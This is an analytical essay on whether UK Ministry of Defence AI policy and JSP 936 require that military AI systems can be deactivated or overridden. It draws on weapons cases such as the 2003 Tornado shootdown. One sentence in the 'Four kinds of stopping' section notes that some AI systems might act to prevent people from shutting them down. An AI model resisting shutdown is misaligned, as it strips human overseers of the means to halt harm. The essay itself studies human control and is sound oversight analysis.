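# Deactivation and human control in UK Ministry of Defence AI policy and JSP 936

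## Britain's defence AI rules and the different ways of stopping a system

The United Kingdom governs its military use of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through two Ministry of Defence (MOD) texts. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out the policy, and *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, turns it into rules for staff and projects. Both cover everything from office software to weapons. It is less clear whether they require that people be able to stop an AI system once it is at work. The MOD might instead rely on what it calls context-appropriate human involvement, a human role whose form and timing depend on the system and its use. It might also rely on life-cycle assurance, the evidence that teams gather, from first concept to disposal, that a system meets its requirements.

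How a system can be stopped matters because a machine that chooses and carries out an action within seconds can do harm before anyone notices that something is wrong. In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the companion to the policy statement, the Ministry of Defence expected new technologies to "compress decision times dramatically" and often to require responses at machine speed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal architecture for autonomous systems, adds that a military system may operate where communications are denied and alongside the systems of allied forces. Even a watchful commander may therefore lack the time or the radio link to intervene, and will not necessarily have authority over the other machines involved.

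In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Britain's Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and in August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets the UK train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson also report "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster, which seem to be about Britain's dependence on American technology that an unreliable ally might turn off.

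### Four kinds of stopping

People who ask whether someone can "stop" a military AI system may have any of four different acts in mind.

Suppose an operator has launched a guided munition and, while it is in flight, sees a bus pull up beside the target. The operator can call off the attack by diverting the munition to empty ground. The munition must stay switched on to receive the new order and steer by it. Calling off an attack therefore depends on a working link and a few seconds left before impact.

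A person can also take back control of a system without stopping the machine. In its Strategy, the Ministry of Defence describes small reconnaissance drones, usually under 200 grams, whose autopilot lets the operator either control them directly or have them fly autonomously along a predefined path. An operator who switches back to direct control ends the drone's autonomous flight, but the drone stays in the air. This requires a working link to the drone and an operator who is ready to take over and practised enough to do it well. The word "disengage" covers both returning control to a person and calling off an attack.

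To deactivate a system is to shut it down after its deployment so that it no longer acts. A crew deactivates a robotic supply vehicle, for example, when it cuts the power because the vehicle is behaving erratically. Deactivation is often not the simplest of the four ways to stop a system, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives several reasons. A system may be distributed, with no single place to switch it off. Some systems might act to prevent people from shutting them down. A system may also be performing a critical task, such as driving, that something else must take over after the shutdown. The supply vehicle can be left where it stopped, but an aircraft whose controls are switched off in flight falls on whatever is below.

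Finally, an organisation can withdraw a system from service, either permanently or until someone has reviewed it. This cannot stop a munition already in the air, but it can address slower problems, such as declining accuracy in a model that identifies vehicles in surveillance pictures. The accuracy of such models changes as the incoming data change or adversaries adapt. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. Nobody has to react within seconds, but someone has to notice the decline and have the authority to withdraw the model from every unit that runs it.

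Writers on AI governance classify these acts in various ways. *The Singapore Consensus* treats off-switches separately from override protocols, which replace a harmful system or its output with a safe one. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a set of questions for grading a country's rules, groups overriding with deactivation but separates both from the question of whether a policy requires a human in the loop, meaning a person whose decision the system needs at some key point. This last distinction is the useful one for the British texts. An officer may approve every target on a list but have no means of stopping the weapon afterwards, while the off-switch may be held by a technician who had no part in choosing the targets. Evidence that a policy provides for human involvement therefore does not show that it provides for any of the four kinds of stopping.

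### The documents and what they bind people to do

The MOD published both the Strategy and *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* on 15 June 2022, as *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) confirms. That paper is by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked with the MOD on its ethical principles for AI. The Strategy is the MOD's plan for recruiting specialists, managing data, working with industry and bringing AI into use at scale, and most of its commitments take the form "we will". *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* is departmental policy on how the MOD will use the technology, and contains the five ethical principles and a position on autonomous weapons. Neither document is legislation, and the policy statement adds that the principles do not change the MOD's existing duties under UK and international law.

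JSP 936 is the more exacting text. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an MOD rule book, and this one had already been issued internally by the time of the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). Version 1.1 of Part 1 was published that November. In a later corporate report, the Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as the "principal policy framework" for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. All MOD staff must apply it in every phase of a system's life, and it specifically names groups ranging from researchers and project sponsors to the equipment's end users. It covers object recognition in surveillance systems, decision-support tools and large language models for personnel work, but not public search engines or low-risk office tools.

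Part 1 of the publication is the directive, which staff have to follow, and Part 2 is guidance on how to comply. In Part 1, "must" marks a compulsory action, while "should" marks recommended good practice, which staff ought still to consider and to apply as far as the context allows. For example, a team must label a digital system that contains AI as AI-based, and failing to do so would breach the directive. When that system gives advice to an operator, the team should also identify other sources of the same information, though failing to do so might be defensible.

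JSP 936 allows departures from its requirements, even those worded as "must". The cover note describes the publication as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist, and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A section on "tailoring" accepts that some AI applications may be unable to meet some of the requirements, in which case the team must assess and manage the additional risk. Older AI still in use need only align with the rules so far as is possible before tailoring applies. The directive is still more than advice, since a team that departs from it has to show its reasoning about risk. But any duty to provide a means of stopping a system would be subject to the same allowances.

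Part 2 is harder to assess from outside. The MOD planned to write it during 2024 and circulated provisional guidance internally in the meantime. In July 2025, *Supporting Resources*, a page of an ethics tool that the MOD's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to create, listed the risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 as unavailable to the public. Some newer guidance is easier to trace. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's commentary, describes an AI Practitioner's Handbook that the Defence AI Centre, the MOD's technical hub for AI, published in 2026 to support compliance with JSP 936. The handbook gives developers and suppliers templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and treats assurance as a cycle that continues after deployment.

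### Autonomous systems and the conditions they work in

The MOD acknowledges in JSP 936 that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous system, and gives a working description in paragraph 32. Such a system takes a high-level goal from human operators, perceives its surroundings and acts to bring about the state they want. It can choose among several courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". Its overall activity may be predictable even when its individual actions are not. If it contains machine learning, it may also be able to change its own actions to some extent without human intervention. The MOD contrasts this with an automated system, which can also run with little human involvement but performs only pre-programmed actions.

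Under the clause about oversight, a drone with a supervisor who can recall it and an otherwise identical drone with no supervisor both count as autonomous. Both qualify because they can choose a course of action unaided, so the label "autonomous" does not establish whether anyone can stop a system.

The description is also narrower than ordinary usage, including the MOD's own. The Strategy called the small drone's path-following mode autonomous, but a drone on a predefined path is doing what someone programmed it to do, so it looks automated by the 2024 description. An operator who knows the path knows where the drone will be in a minute and can plan when to step in. When a system composes its own course of action, the operator may learn what it has chosen only by watching it. The line between automated and autonomous is not sharp. The Strategy has a spectrum of five levels, from "human operated"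 to "highly autonomous", and JSP 936 applies at all of them. JSP 936 notes that higher autonomy typically leaves less room for human decisions inside the control loop, and it requires staff to take that into account when they apply the rules.

JSP 936 also covers digital systems, which process data and give information to a person or another system. Their mistakes can be harder to see. If a language model produces a believable but wrong answer, an officer may make a bad decision based on it, and switching the model off may no longer help by the time anyone finds the error.

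The directive refers throughout to an AI system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which its developers designed it and in which tests have shown that it works acceptably. If developers designed, trained and tested an image classifier on clear daytime pictures of desert roads, those conditions are its ODD. At night, in snow, or against an enemy who has painted his lorries to confuse it, the classifier may still return confident answers, but nobody has shown that they are accurate. The Ministry of Defence accepts that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside its ODD and may make errors even inside it. Keeping a system within its ODD therefore makes it necessary to stop the system less often, but does not remove the need entirely.

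The rules on the ODD vary in strictness. A team that buys a civilian robotic or autonomous system must identify how military conditions differ from those its makers had in mind, and test the AI accordingly. For digital systems, the corresponding paragraph uses "should" rather than "must" for identifying the ODD. But a later paragraph, which does not distinguish between types of system, states that the approved ODD "must be clearly defined in the operating context". The stricter wording presumably applies once a system is in use.

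### Two words that do not appear

The words "deactivate" and "disengage" do not appear in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* or in Part 1 of JSP 936. The nearest term in the policy statement is "decommissioning", which the Ministry of Defence uses for the last stage at which someone must hold defined responsibility for a system. In JSP 936 the nearest phrases are "halted in a safe manner" and "taken out of use", both in paragraph 91, on unacceptable ethical risks. The Ministry of Defence also mentions in passing that it wants training to include unusual cases that "trigger reversionary ways of working". This presumably means falling back on older or more manual methods, which is fairly close to returning control to a person, but the remark is about what training should cover and not about a feature of the machine.

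The absence of two words proves little, because a drafter can impose a duty without using its usual name. A rule that a train must brake when the driver lets go of the handle requires a means of stopping, though it never mentions deactivation. A rule that people must remain in control of a system's effects may require one too, depending on what "control" means in that case. Conversely, a text could explicitly recommend an off-switch but, by using "should", leave a team free to build the system without one. A search of the public texts also cannot rule out advice on shutdown in the MOD's unpublished guidance, although such guidance would not bind anyone. A clause matters for what it would oblige a team to build or an operator to do, and for which of the four kinds of stopping would then be possible.

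## The 2022 policy on weapons: live supervision or limits set in advance

The one rule specifically about weapons in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* is that there "must be context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify ...". The Ministry of Defence gives two examples of such involvement, "some form of real-time human supervision" and control through "the setting of a system's operational parameters". Operational parameters are the instructions and limits people give a weapon, such as an area, a period or a type of target.

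In the policy, "must" applies to human involvement in general, and "or" separates the two examples, live supervision and limits set in advance, so a weapon that relies on preset limits does not need supervision as well. Suppose the Royal Air Force (RAF) buys a munition that searches for air-defence radars. Before launch, an officer sets it to search an area ten kilometres square for thirty minutes, to attack only one type of transmitter and to crash on open ground if it finds none. The munition has no radio receiver, because the enemy would try to jam one. The officer's limits count as human involvement under the policy. Yet if a column of refugees stops beside the radar ten minutes after launch, nobody can call off the attack, take over the controls or shut the munition down. The RAF could only withdraw the rest of its stock from service afterwards. A team could add a receiver and let the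 officer change the search area in flight, but the policy does not require this.

The first option, live supervision, does not explicitly require that the supervisor be able to stop the weapon. In a paper for UN talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) described supervisory control as the ability to intervene and deactivate a system. For that, an operator needs to understand the situation, have enough time to intervene and have a means of doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. The MOD did not adopt that description, and "some form of" supervision might conceivably cover an officer who watches a video feed from a weapon that accepts no commands. That would be a strained reading, since someone who can change nothing is only watching, but the text does not exclude it.

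### The MOD's reasons, and what Annex C rules out

The MOD generally judges AI by its outcomes and avoids ruling out ideas "when they are still on the drawing board". In the policy, it compares AI to electricity. Planners of a large electrical system start with what they want it to achieve, and engineers deal with safety in design, manufacture, use and disposal. The MOD expects AI to be made safe in the same way, and regards "early self-imposed limitations" as arbitrary and likely to go out of date. A universal requirement for an abort function would be such a limitation.

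The MOD believes that people can exert "satisfactory and rigorous human control" over AI without always supervising it in real time, and that constant supervision may be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". But its default is human-machine teaming, in which people and AI share the work, and it denies that more autonomous systems are necessarily more capable. It also expects that AI can provide speed and accuracy without taking on "problematic levels of discretion or judgement".

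The claim about performance is a good reason not to require constant supervision of every weapon, but a much weaker reason to leave out the means of intervening. If the radar-hunting munition had a receiver and nobody sent it a message, it would fly and attack exactly as it does without one. A receiver adds weight and gives an enemy something to jam or hack, and these drawbacks might well justify omitting it from a particular weapon. However, the MOD does not make that argument in the policy, and its stated reasons would be compatible with a rule that teams provide an abort function wherever practicable.

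If nobody can intervene after launch, the parameters have to do all the work, and the policy contains little about what they should be. The British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with a treaty provision on weapons reviews, raised this in Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons recognises that lines need to be drawn*. It considers two things necessary for meaningful human control: control over how long and over what area a system operates, and an understanding of its target profiles, the patterns that trigger it to apply force. It found neither in the policy. As written, an instruction to "attack tanks", with no boundary and no time limit, would be an operational parameter, although the MOD could reply that such an instruction would rarely be appropriate to the context. (JSP 936 later required bounds of some kind on AI systems.)

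Annex C of the policy, on lethal autonomous weapon systems, sounds firmer than the main text but excludes nothing that the main text's rule doesn't already exclude. In it, the MOD calls it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, and says the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from 2024, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under this definition, the radar-hunting munition is not fully autonomous, because an officer set its parameters.

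In the annex, the MOD opposes systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". That lifecycle includes the minutes in which a weapon attacks, but requiring involvement at every moment would be inconsistent with the MOD's acceptance of control through parameters. The UN submission supports a less demanding reading, in which involvement must occur "at numerous points" in a system's life, through qualified people who "influence, direct or limit" what it does. Setting a limit before launch is one of those points. According to Annex B, the panel of outside experts who advised the MOD on its ethical principles took no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

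### A ship facing hypersonic missiles

The MOD gives one example of how live supervision could make a defence too slow. A ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which travel at least five times the speed of sound, may need defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than a person could react. The policy gives no speeds or times, so the figure here is only illustrative.

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. For an antenna 30 metres above the sea and a missile at 10 metres, the radar horizon is about 36 km, using the usual approximation of 4.12 × (√30 + √10). A missile at Mach 5, roughly 1.7 km per second near sea level, covers that distance in about 21 seconds, while one at 300 metres per second takes two minutes.

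The crew has less time than that to decide. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a reliable track, and the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 km away. If the ship's interceptor averages 1 km per second, it needs another 5 seconds to travel that far.

| Illustrative timing | Mach 5 missile | 300 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight at 36 km to impact | 21 seconds | 120 seconds |
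| From first sight to the 5 km mark | 18 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Left for a decision, after tracking and interceptor flight | 8 seconds | 93 seconds |

The Mach 5 column is a harsh case. Hypersonic weapons usually fly high, where the air is thin, for much of their journey, and a powerful radar may detect them much earlier. But an enemy is likely to fire several at once.

In eight seconds an operator can press a button but can hardly check whether the radar is right, and four missiles arriving together would leave two seconds for each. So the MOD is right that requiring human approval for every shot could mean losing the ship. The argument is much weaker for the slower missile, where an officer has a minute and a half to look at the track, check for friendly aircraft and ask a colleague.

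Automatic fire still leaves the crew with several choices. The captain decides whether to switch on the automatic mode, and can switch it off when the threat has passed or when a friendly helicopter is due. The crew can set sectors so that, for example, the system fires only at objects approaching from the east and leaves a safe corridor for aircraft to the west. They can also restrict automatic fire to objects above a certain speed and keep human approval for everything slower. No airliner flies at Mach 5, so a limit set at that speed would prevent automatic fire on an airliner, one of the worst possible mistakes. An operator who sees something wrong can also order the system to hold fire, which prevents further launches but does not stop an interceptor already in the air.

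In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords inquiry, Watts pointed out that air defence systems have worked within set control parameters for decades to protect British forces from attacks that leave little time to respond. One example Watts gave is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. In separate evidence on AI in weapons, Breeze (2023) said that Phalanx has autonomous features but that a human operator decides or authorises. The two accounts are compatible if the operator authorises the mode of operation and the gun then determines when to fire.

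A hold-fire switch does not slow the defence down, because the system fires by default unless someone stops it. The ship example therefore supports firing without prior approval, but it does not justify removing the ability to stop. A ship is also an unusually favourable setting for automatic fire, because the crew is on board and needs no radio link, the targets are missiles, and there are usually few civilians nearby. The policy does not limit control through parameters to such settings, to defence, or to threats that arrive within seconds. The officer who launches the radar-hunting munition does not face the same time pressure and may have had hours to plan the attack.

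### The Tornado shot down in March 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. The case involved both preset rules and people who had the power to hold fire, although British policy did not govern the American crew and the shooting happened long before the MOD wrote its AI rules.

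The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as a friend and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew launched in self-defence. The Board listed "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, meaning that the crew was working without direct contact with its battalion headquarters, not that the battery fired by itself. The crew's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its only contact was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

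The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, several times as long as the ship's crew would have against a Mach 5 missile. The crew could have waited, and the Board concluded that the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. Delaying the launch, the most basic form of stopping, would probably have saved both men. The published findings cover the decision to launch, but not whether the crew could have diverted or destroyed the missile in flight.

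The Board's account also helps explain why the crew did not wait. The US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused more on generic threats than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Without a proper link to headquarters, the crew could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft. Two identification signals might have marked the Tornado as friendly. The battery lacked the codes for the simpler one, and the aircraft did not answer the encrypted one because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the airmen did not know about.

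The preset rules mattered at least as much. The criteria in the Patriot computer were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. A Tornado beginning its descent towards the airfield happened to meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to prevent a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

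Measured against the ICRC's conditions for supervisory control, the crew had a mechanism for stopping and a little time, but a poor understanding of the situation. Individual carelessness does not explain the failure. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the Commons that there was no single cause.

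The case lends some support to the MOD's view that having a person at the controls does not guarantee good control, and that well-chosen parameters can do more to ensure it. Tighter criteria might have kept the false symbol off the display. But the case also shows the risk of relying on parameters alone. The people who set the criteria did not foresee that a friendly jet with a broken transponder would fit them, and then only someone on the spot could have caught the mistake, by pausing or asking another unit. A battery in a fully automatic mode with the same criteria would presumably have fired too, without allowing the minute in which a person might have hesitated.

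### From "human control" to "human involvement" and back

The idea that human control can be spread over a weapon's whole life is older than the 2022 policy. In August 2018 the UK submitted a working paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints* to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Its subtitle, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, refers to "human control over weapon development and targeting cycles". On this view, an engineer who restricts what a weapon can do and an officer who later chooses its target both contribute to control. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, said the paper repeated the government's view that existing law was sufficient from the design of weapons to their disposal, and welcomed its willingness to discuss how to deliver and assure human control.

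Other participants were more concerned with what happens after launch. At the April 2018 session, one characteristic that delegations suggested for identifying the weapons at issue was "neither human control after activation nor subordination to the chain of command", according to a chair's summary held by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The British approach treats control after activation as one of many contributions to human control, which worried campaigners. In a November 2020 letter published by Article 36, they welcomed a second UK paper, *The human role in autonomous warfare*, but feared that control might focus too heavily on early research and development. They wanted more attention to how people keep control in operations.

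The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied with an assurance that the operation of its weapons "will always be under human control" and that none would be capable of attacking targets without it. Eighteen months later, the policy set the standard as "context-appropriate human involvement". Read literally, this standard is weaker, because the radar-hunting munition has plainly had human involvement, but it is at least debatable whether it is "under human control" during its half-hour search. The MOD may have meant the same thing by both phrases, though. It already held the life-cycle view when it wrote the letter, and in the 2022 policy it still described preset parameters as a kind of control.

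The new phrase was not yet fully worked out. Three months after the policy appeared, Goldie (2022), in a written answer to Parliament titled *Autonomous Weapons*, said that officials were still exploring how to put the policy into practice, including "further elaboration" of context-appropriate human involvement. The policy's Responsibility principle had said that the level of human "control" would vary with the system and its context. When the United Kingdom repeated this part of the principle at the UN talks in 2023, it changed "control" to "involvement". That edit makes sense if control is the result to be achieved in every case and involvement is the means, which can differ.

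In 2024, the MOD described human involvement as the means of achieving meaningful human control. The cover note to JSP 936 bases the ministry's policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement appropriate to the context. A footnote to paragraph 35 goes further, requiring that there always be human involvement that "achieves meaningful human control over the operation and effects of the autonomous system". The UK's submission to the UN that year likewise states that human involvement "must result in" meaningful human control.

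The 2024 wording adds a test of whether the human involvement works. Under the 2022 wording, the team behind the radar-hunting munition could point to the officer who set the box and the timer, and then argue about whether that involvement was appropriate. Now the team also has to show that the box and the timer give people meaningful control over what the munition does and whom it harms. If the box contains a civilian airport whose radar resembles the target, the officer's involvement may not amount to meaningful control. Paragraph 58 of JSP 936 supports this test by requiring the team to record, for every agreed context of use, where human involvement occurs and who is accountable. The team must also re-examine the manner of control when the context changes, such as when the munition is moved from a desert to a coastal city.

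The MOD does not define "meaningful" in the directive, and the UN submission describes it only as enough to satisfy British policies, ethical principles and humanitarian law. That is nearly circular, because the policy to be satisfied itself uses the phrase. A team could meet the standard with parameters alone and no abort function if it can show that the parameters are tight enough. The 2024 wording makes that harder to show for a weapon that searches a large area for hours than for one that flies for forty seconds.

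### What a weapons review could demand

The legal review of new weapons is another point at which someone might insist that a weapon include a means of stopping it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break the Protocol or any other applicable rule of international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so a review can begin while the design can still be changed. Goldie told Parliament that Britain's reviews are carried out by serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the MOD's in-house think tank.

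No rule in the Protocol explicitly requires a weapon to have an abort function. The closest is Article 57, which requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The more usual view is that this duty applies for as long as the attacker is able to cancel, and that a weapon that cannot be recalled calls for more care before launch. One could argue that such a weapon makes the duty impossible to perform, but armies lawfully fire artillery shells, which cannot be recalled either.

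A lawyer could still make an abort function a condition of lawful use, because the review covers "some or all circumstances". The radar-hunting munition might be lawful over empty desert, where little is likely to change in half an hour, but unlawful over a town unless an operator can call it off. The longer the gap between the last human decision and the attack, the stronger the case for a recall link. But the MOD could often satisfy the lawyer by cutting the search to five minutes or shrinking the search area instead. The lawyer would therefore probably require a lower risk to civilians and let the team choose how to achieve it. A lawyer seems unlikely to demand a way to abort each interceptor fired by the ship's defences, which fire at missiles over open water within seconds of detecting them.

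JSP 936 adds that a project must seek legal advice at its start and at any relevant later stage. Under paragraph 48, the project must also clearly communicate to the people concerned any "systems of control" that keep the use of the AI within the law. If a lawyer approved the munition only with a recall link, the team would have to tell the operators so, and a commander could not treat the link as optional. But paragraph 48 does not itself require anyone to build a control.

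A favourable legal review also does not establish that a weapon has meaningful human control. In the 2022 policy, the MOD says it will decide the scope of human involvement in a "similarly" systematic way, which suggests a process alongside the legal review. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by the campaign group Article 36, explored how states might strengthen their national reviews to evaluate the capacity for meaningful human control as well. As things stand, a military lawyer could find the radar-hunting munition lawful without a receiver, and the MOD could still refuse to buy it because the officer's control was not meaningful enough. In that case, the demand for an abort function would come from British policy, which the MOD can change without amending any treaty.

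## The five ethical principles beside the NATO and US-led texts that name deactivation

The 2022 rule on human involvement covers only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy's five ethical principles cover all of the MOD's AI, "from battlespace to back office", so a general duty to make systems stoppable would most naturally appear there. The Ministry of Defence gives each principle a one-sentence headline and a few paragraphs of explanation. In shortened form, the headlines are:

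- Human-centricity: the MOD must assess how an AI system affects people, for better and for worse, over the system's whole life.
- Responsibility: it must be clear which people are responsible for a system and accountable for its outcomes, with "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised throughout their lifecycles".
- Understanding: the people who deal with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers must explicitly provide for this.
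- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible for a system must act in advance to reduce the risk of unintended bias or harm, including harm that arises as the system learns or moves to a new use.
- Reliability: systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence repeats the principles' full headlines and requires project plans to include steps for meeting them. It expects that teams will almost always have to balance the principles against each other, and that they will also consider military requirements and operational effectiveness. So even a principle that clearly favoured a stop function might not be enough to secure one in a particular project.

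### How the MOD wrote the principles

The MOD developed the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation over more than 18 months, consulting over 100 experts. According to RTAU, as the centre was later called, the consultation deliberately included critics of defence. In its workshops, people from universities, industry and the MOD invented future scenarios for military AI and discussed how a government should respond to each. The MOD then tested the draft principles against hypothetical uses of AI and the typical life cycle of a system.

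The MOD also convened a panel of outside experts and senior officials. The panel has no power to make decisions, but the MOD says in *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, a web page on the panel's role, that the panel's expertise "underpinned" the principles. The panel saw a draft at its first meeting, on 1 March 2021, when the second principle was called Accountability. Officials asked whether that principle's language about varying levels of human control diluted its message.

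The answers recorded in the minutes of the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) come close to proposing the kind of principle that Britain lacks. One comment was that meaningful control was complex enough to deserve its own principle. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 wanted to separate accountability from control. Merel Ekelhof, who was on exchange at the Pentagon's AI centre, agreed that each should have its own principle, but doubted that control was a relevant concept beyond weapons, because people already delegate or automate much of it in other tools.

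The MOD brought back a revised draft on 26 March, and members discussed whether the second principle should do more to explain the benefits of human control (*AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, 2021). When the panel met again on 7 October, officials reported only minor changes of wording (*AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, 2021). Control stayed inside what became the Responsibility principle. A separate principle on control would have been an obvious place to mention switching systems off, though it might not have done so.

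### Responsibility and the duty holder

Of the five principles, responsibility comes closest to requiring a means of stopping a system. Its headline requires "clearly defined means" of control, and the explanation adds that the MOD must state the "nature and limitations of that control". This is mainly a duty to be clear. The team behind the radar-hunting munition could write that an officer controls it by setting an area, a time limit and a target type, and that nobody can recall it after launch. That would define the means and admit the limitation, but it would not establish that the control is good enough.

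In the explanation, the MOD also calls the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes "essential". For a weapon, the outcome that matters most is who or what it hits. The officer who set the munition's limits judged the range of possible outcomes, but cannot judge the particular one, such as an attack on a radar with refugees beside it. The word "ability" also suggests that a person can still exercise judgement while the system is working. But in the same sentence the MOD accepts that the level of control will vary with the context and the system, so a team could reply that judgement before launch is the appropriate level for this munition.

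The most useful clause for anyone who wants a stop function is about the duty holder, a person whom a defence organisation designates to manage activities that could endanger life. Nobody may deploy or use an AI system without clear lines of responsibility, and the duty holder should not accept these "unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control commensurate with the various risks". This gives the duty holder grounds to refuse. If a project offered the Army a robotic supply vehicle that would drive around a camp where soldiers sleep in tents, the duty holder could reply that she cannot control that risk without a remote cut-off. The project would then have to fit one, reduce the risk in some other way or convince her that the cut-off is unnecessary.

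It is still her decision. Another duty holder might accept a speed limit of five kilometres per hour and a fence around the tents, and the principle would allow that. The clause therefore supports a demand for a stop function where the other controls are too weak for the risk, but not in every system.

JSP 936 makes the issue harder to overlook. Teams must analyse how they divide functions between people and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy, partly to ensure that humans remain "accountable for, and in control of, the effects of the system". If a team lists the supply vehicle's functions and finds that nobody is assigned to stop it, the analysis will at least record the gap, though the team could then fill it by assigning the task to the machine.

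### What the other four principles could support

Bias and harm mitigation offers the next best argument. The Ministry of Defence lists "setting safeguards and performance thresholds throughout the system lifecycle" as one way to reduce harm, and the harms it covers include unintended military harm from a system's unpredictability. An abort function is a safeguard against that harm. However, the principle requires mitigation "wherever possible" without saying which safeguards to use, and a limit on where a system can go is also a safeguard. Panel members seem to have thought of limits first. In July 2022, the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2022) noted that "bounded autonomy" would be a key way to manage concerns about systems that adapt.

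Performance thresholds are a better basis for withdrawing a system from service. Suppose a unit requires its vehicle-recognition model to identify at least 95 per cent of test pictures correctly each month, and it scores 88 per cent one month. A threshold has little point unless somebody acts when the system falls below it, and the natural action is to stop using the model until someone repairs it. A monthly threshold does not help an operator who sees the model make a single bad identification.

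Under the Understanding principle, the MOD expects that some staff will need to know when they should not use a system, and its "potential fail states", the conditions it may end up in when something goes wrong. This knowledge helps staff use a stop function well, but the principle does not itself create one. A drone that loses its radio link might circle, land or fly home, and an operator who knows which it will do can decide whether to intervene before the link is lost. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could have held fire, but did not understand its situation well enough to do so.

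In JSP 936, the MOD accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision, and relies on testing to establish how well the system performs overall. A commander can use the test results to decide whether to deploy a system, but they are less useful to an operator who has ten seconds to judge whether a particular target is a mistake.

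In February 2024, the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that operators of autonomous weapons need training that gives them the confidence and capacity to override decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) also says the ethical principles further enshrine the commitment to meaningful human control. Training someone to override a weapon makes sense only if the weapon can be overridden, so the government presumably expects some weapons to allow this, but it did not promise that all would.

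Under the human-centricity principle, the MOD acknowledges that using a system may be unethical if the harm to people outweighs the benefits, which would justify cancelling a project or withdrawing a system from service. JSP 936 also requires teams to assess the impact of each mode and level of autonomy separately. If a drone can fly with or without a supervisor, the team has to consider how many more people the unsupervised mode might harm. The assessment could produce strong evidence for keeping a supervisor who can intervene. But the principle requires effects to be "as positive as possible" while taking account of military necessity, which could favour the unsupervised mode.

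Reliability gives the least support, because it is about making failures rare. On the day the policy appeared, RTAU published a summary in which systems had to be "demonstrably safe" as well as reliable, robust and secure, and in which the headline called for regular monitoring, auditing and evaluation. The published headline includes neither the safety requirement nor the call for monitoring, so RTAU may have been working from an earlier draft. The practical loss is probably small, because the explanatory text still calls for regular review and testing of a system's performance parameters and the policy has a separate part on safety, although monitoring is how somebody would learn that a system needs stopping.

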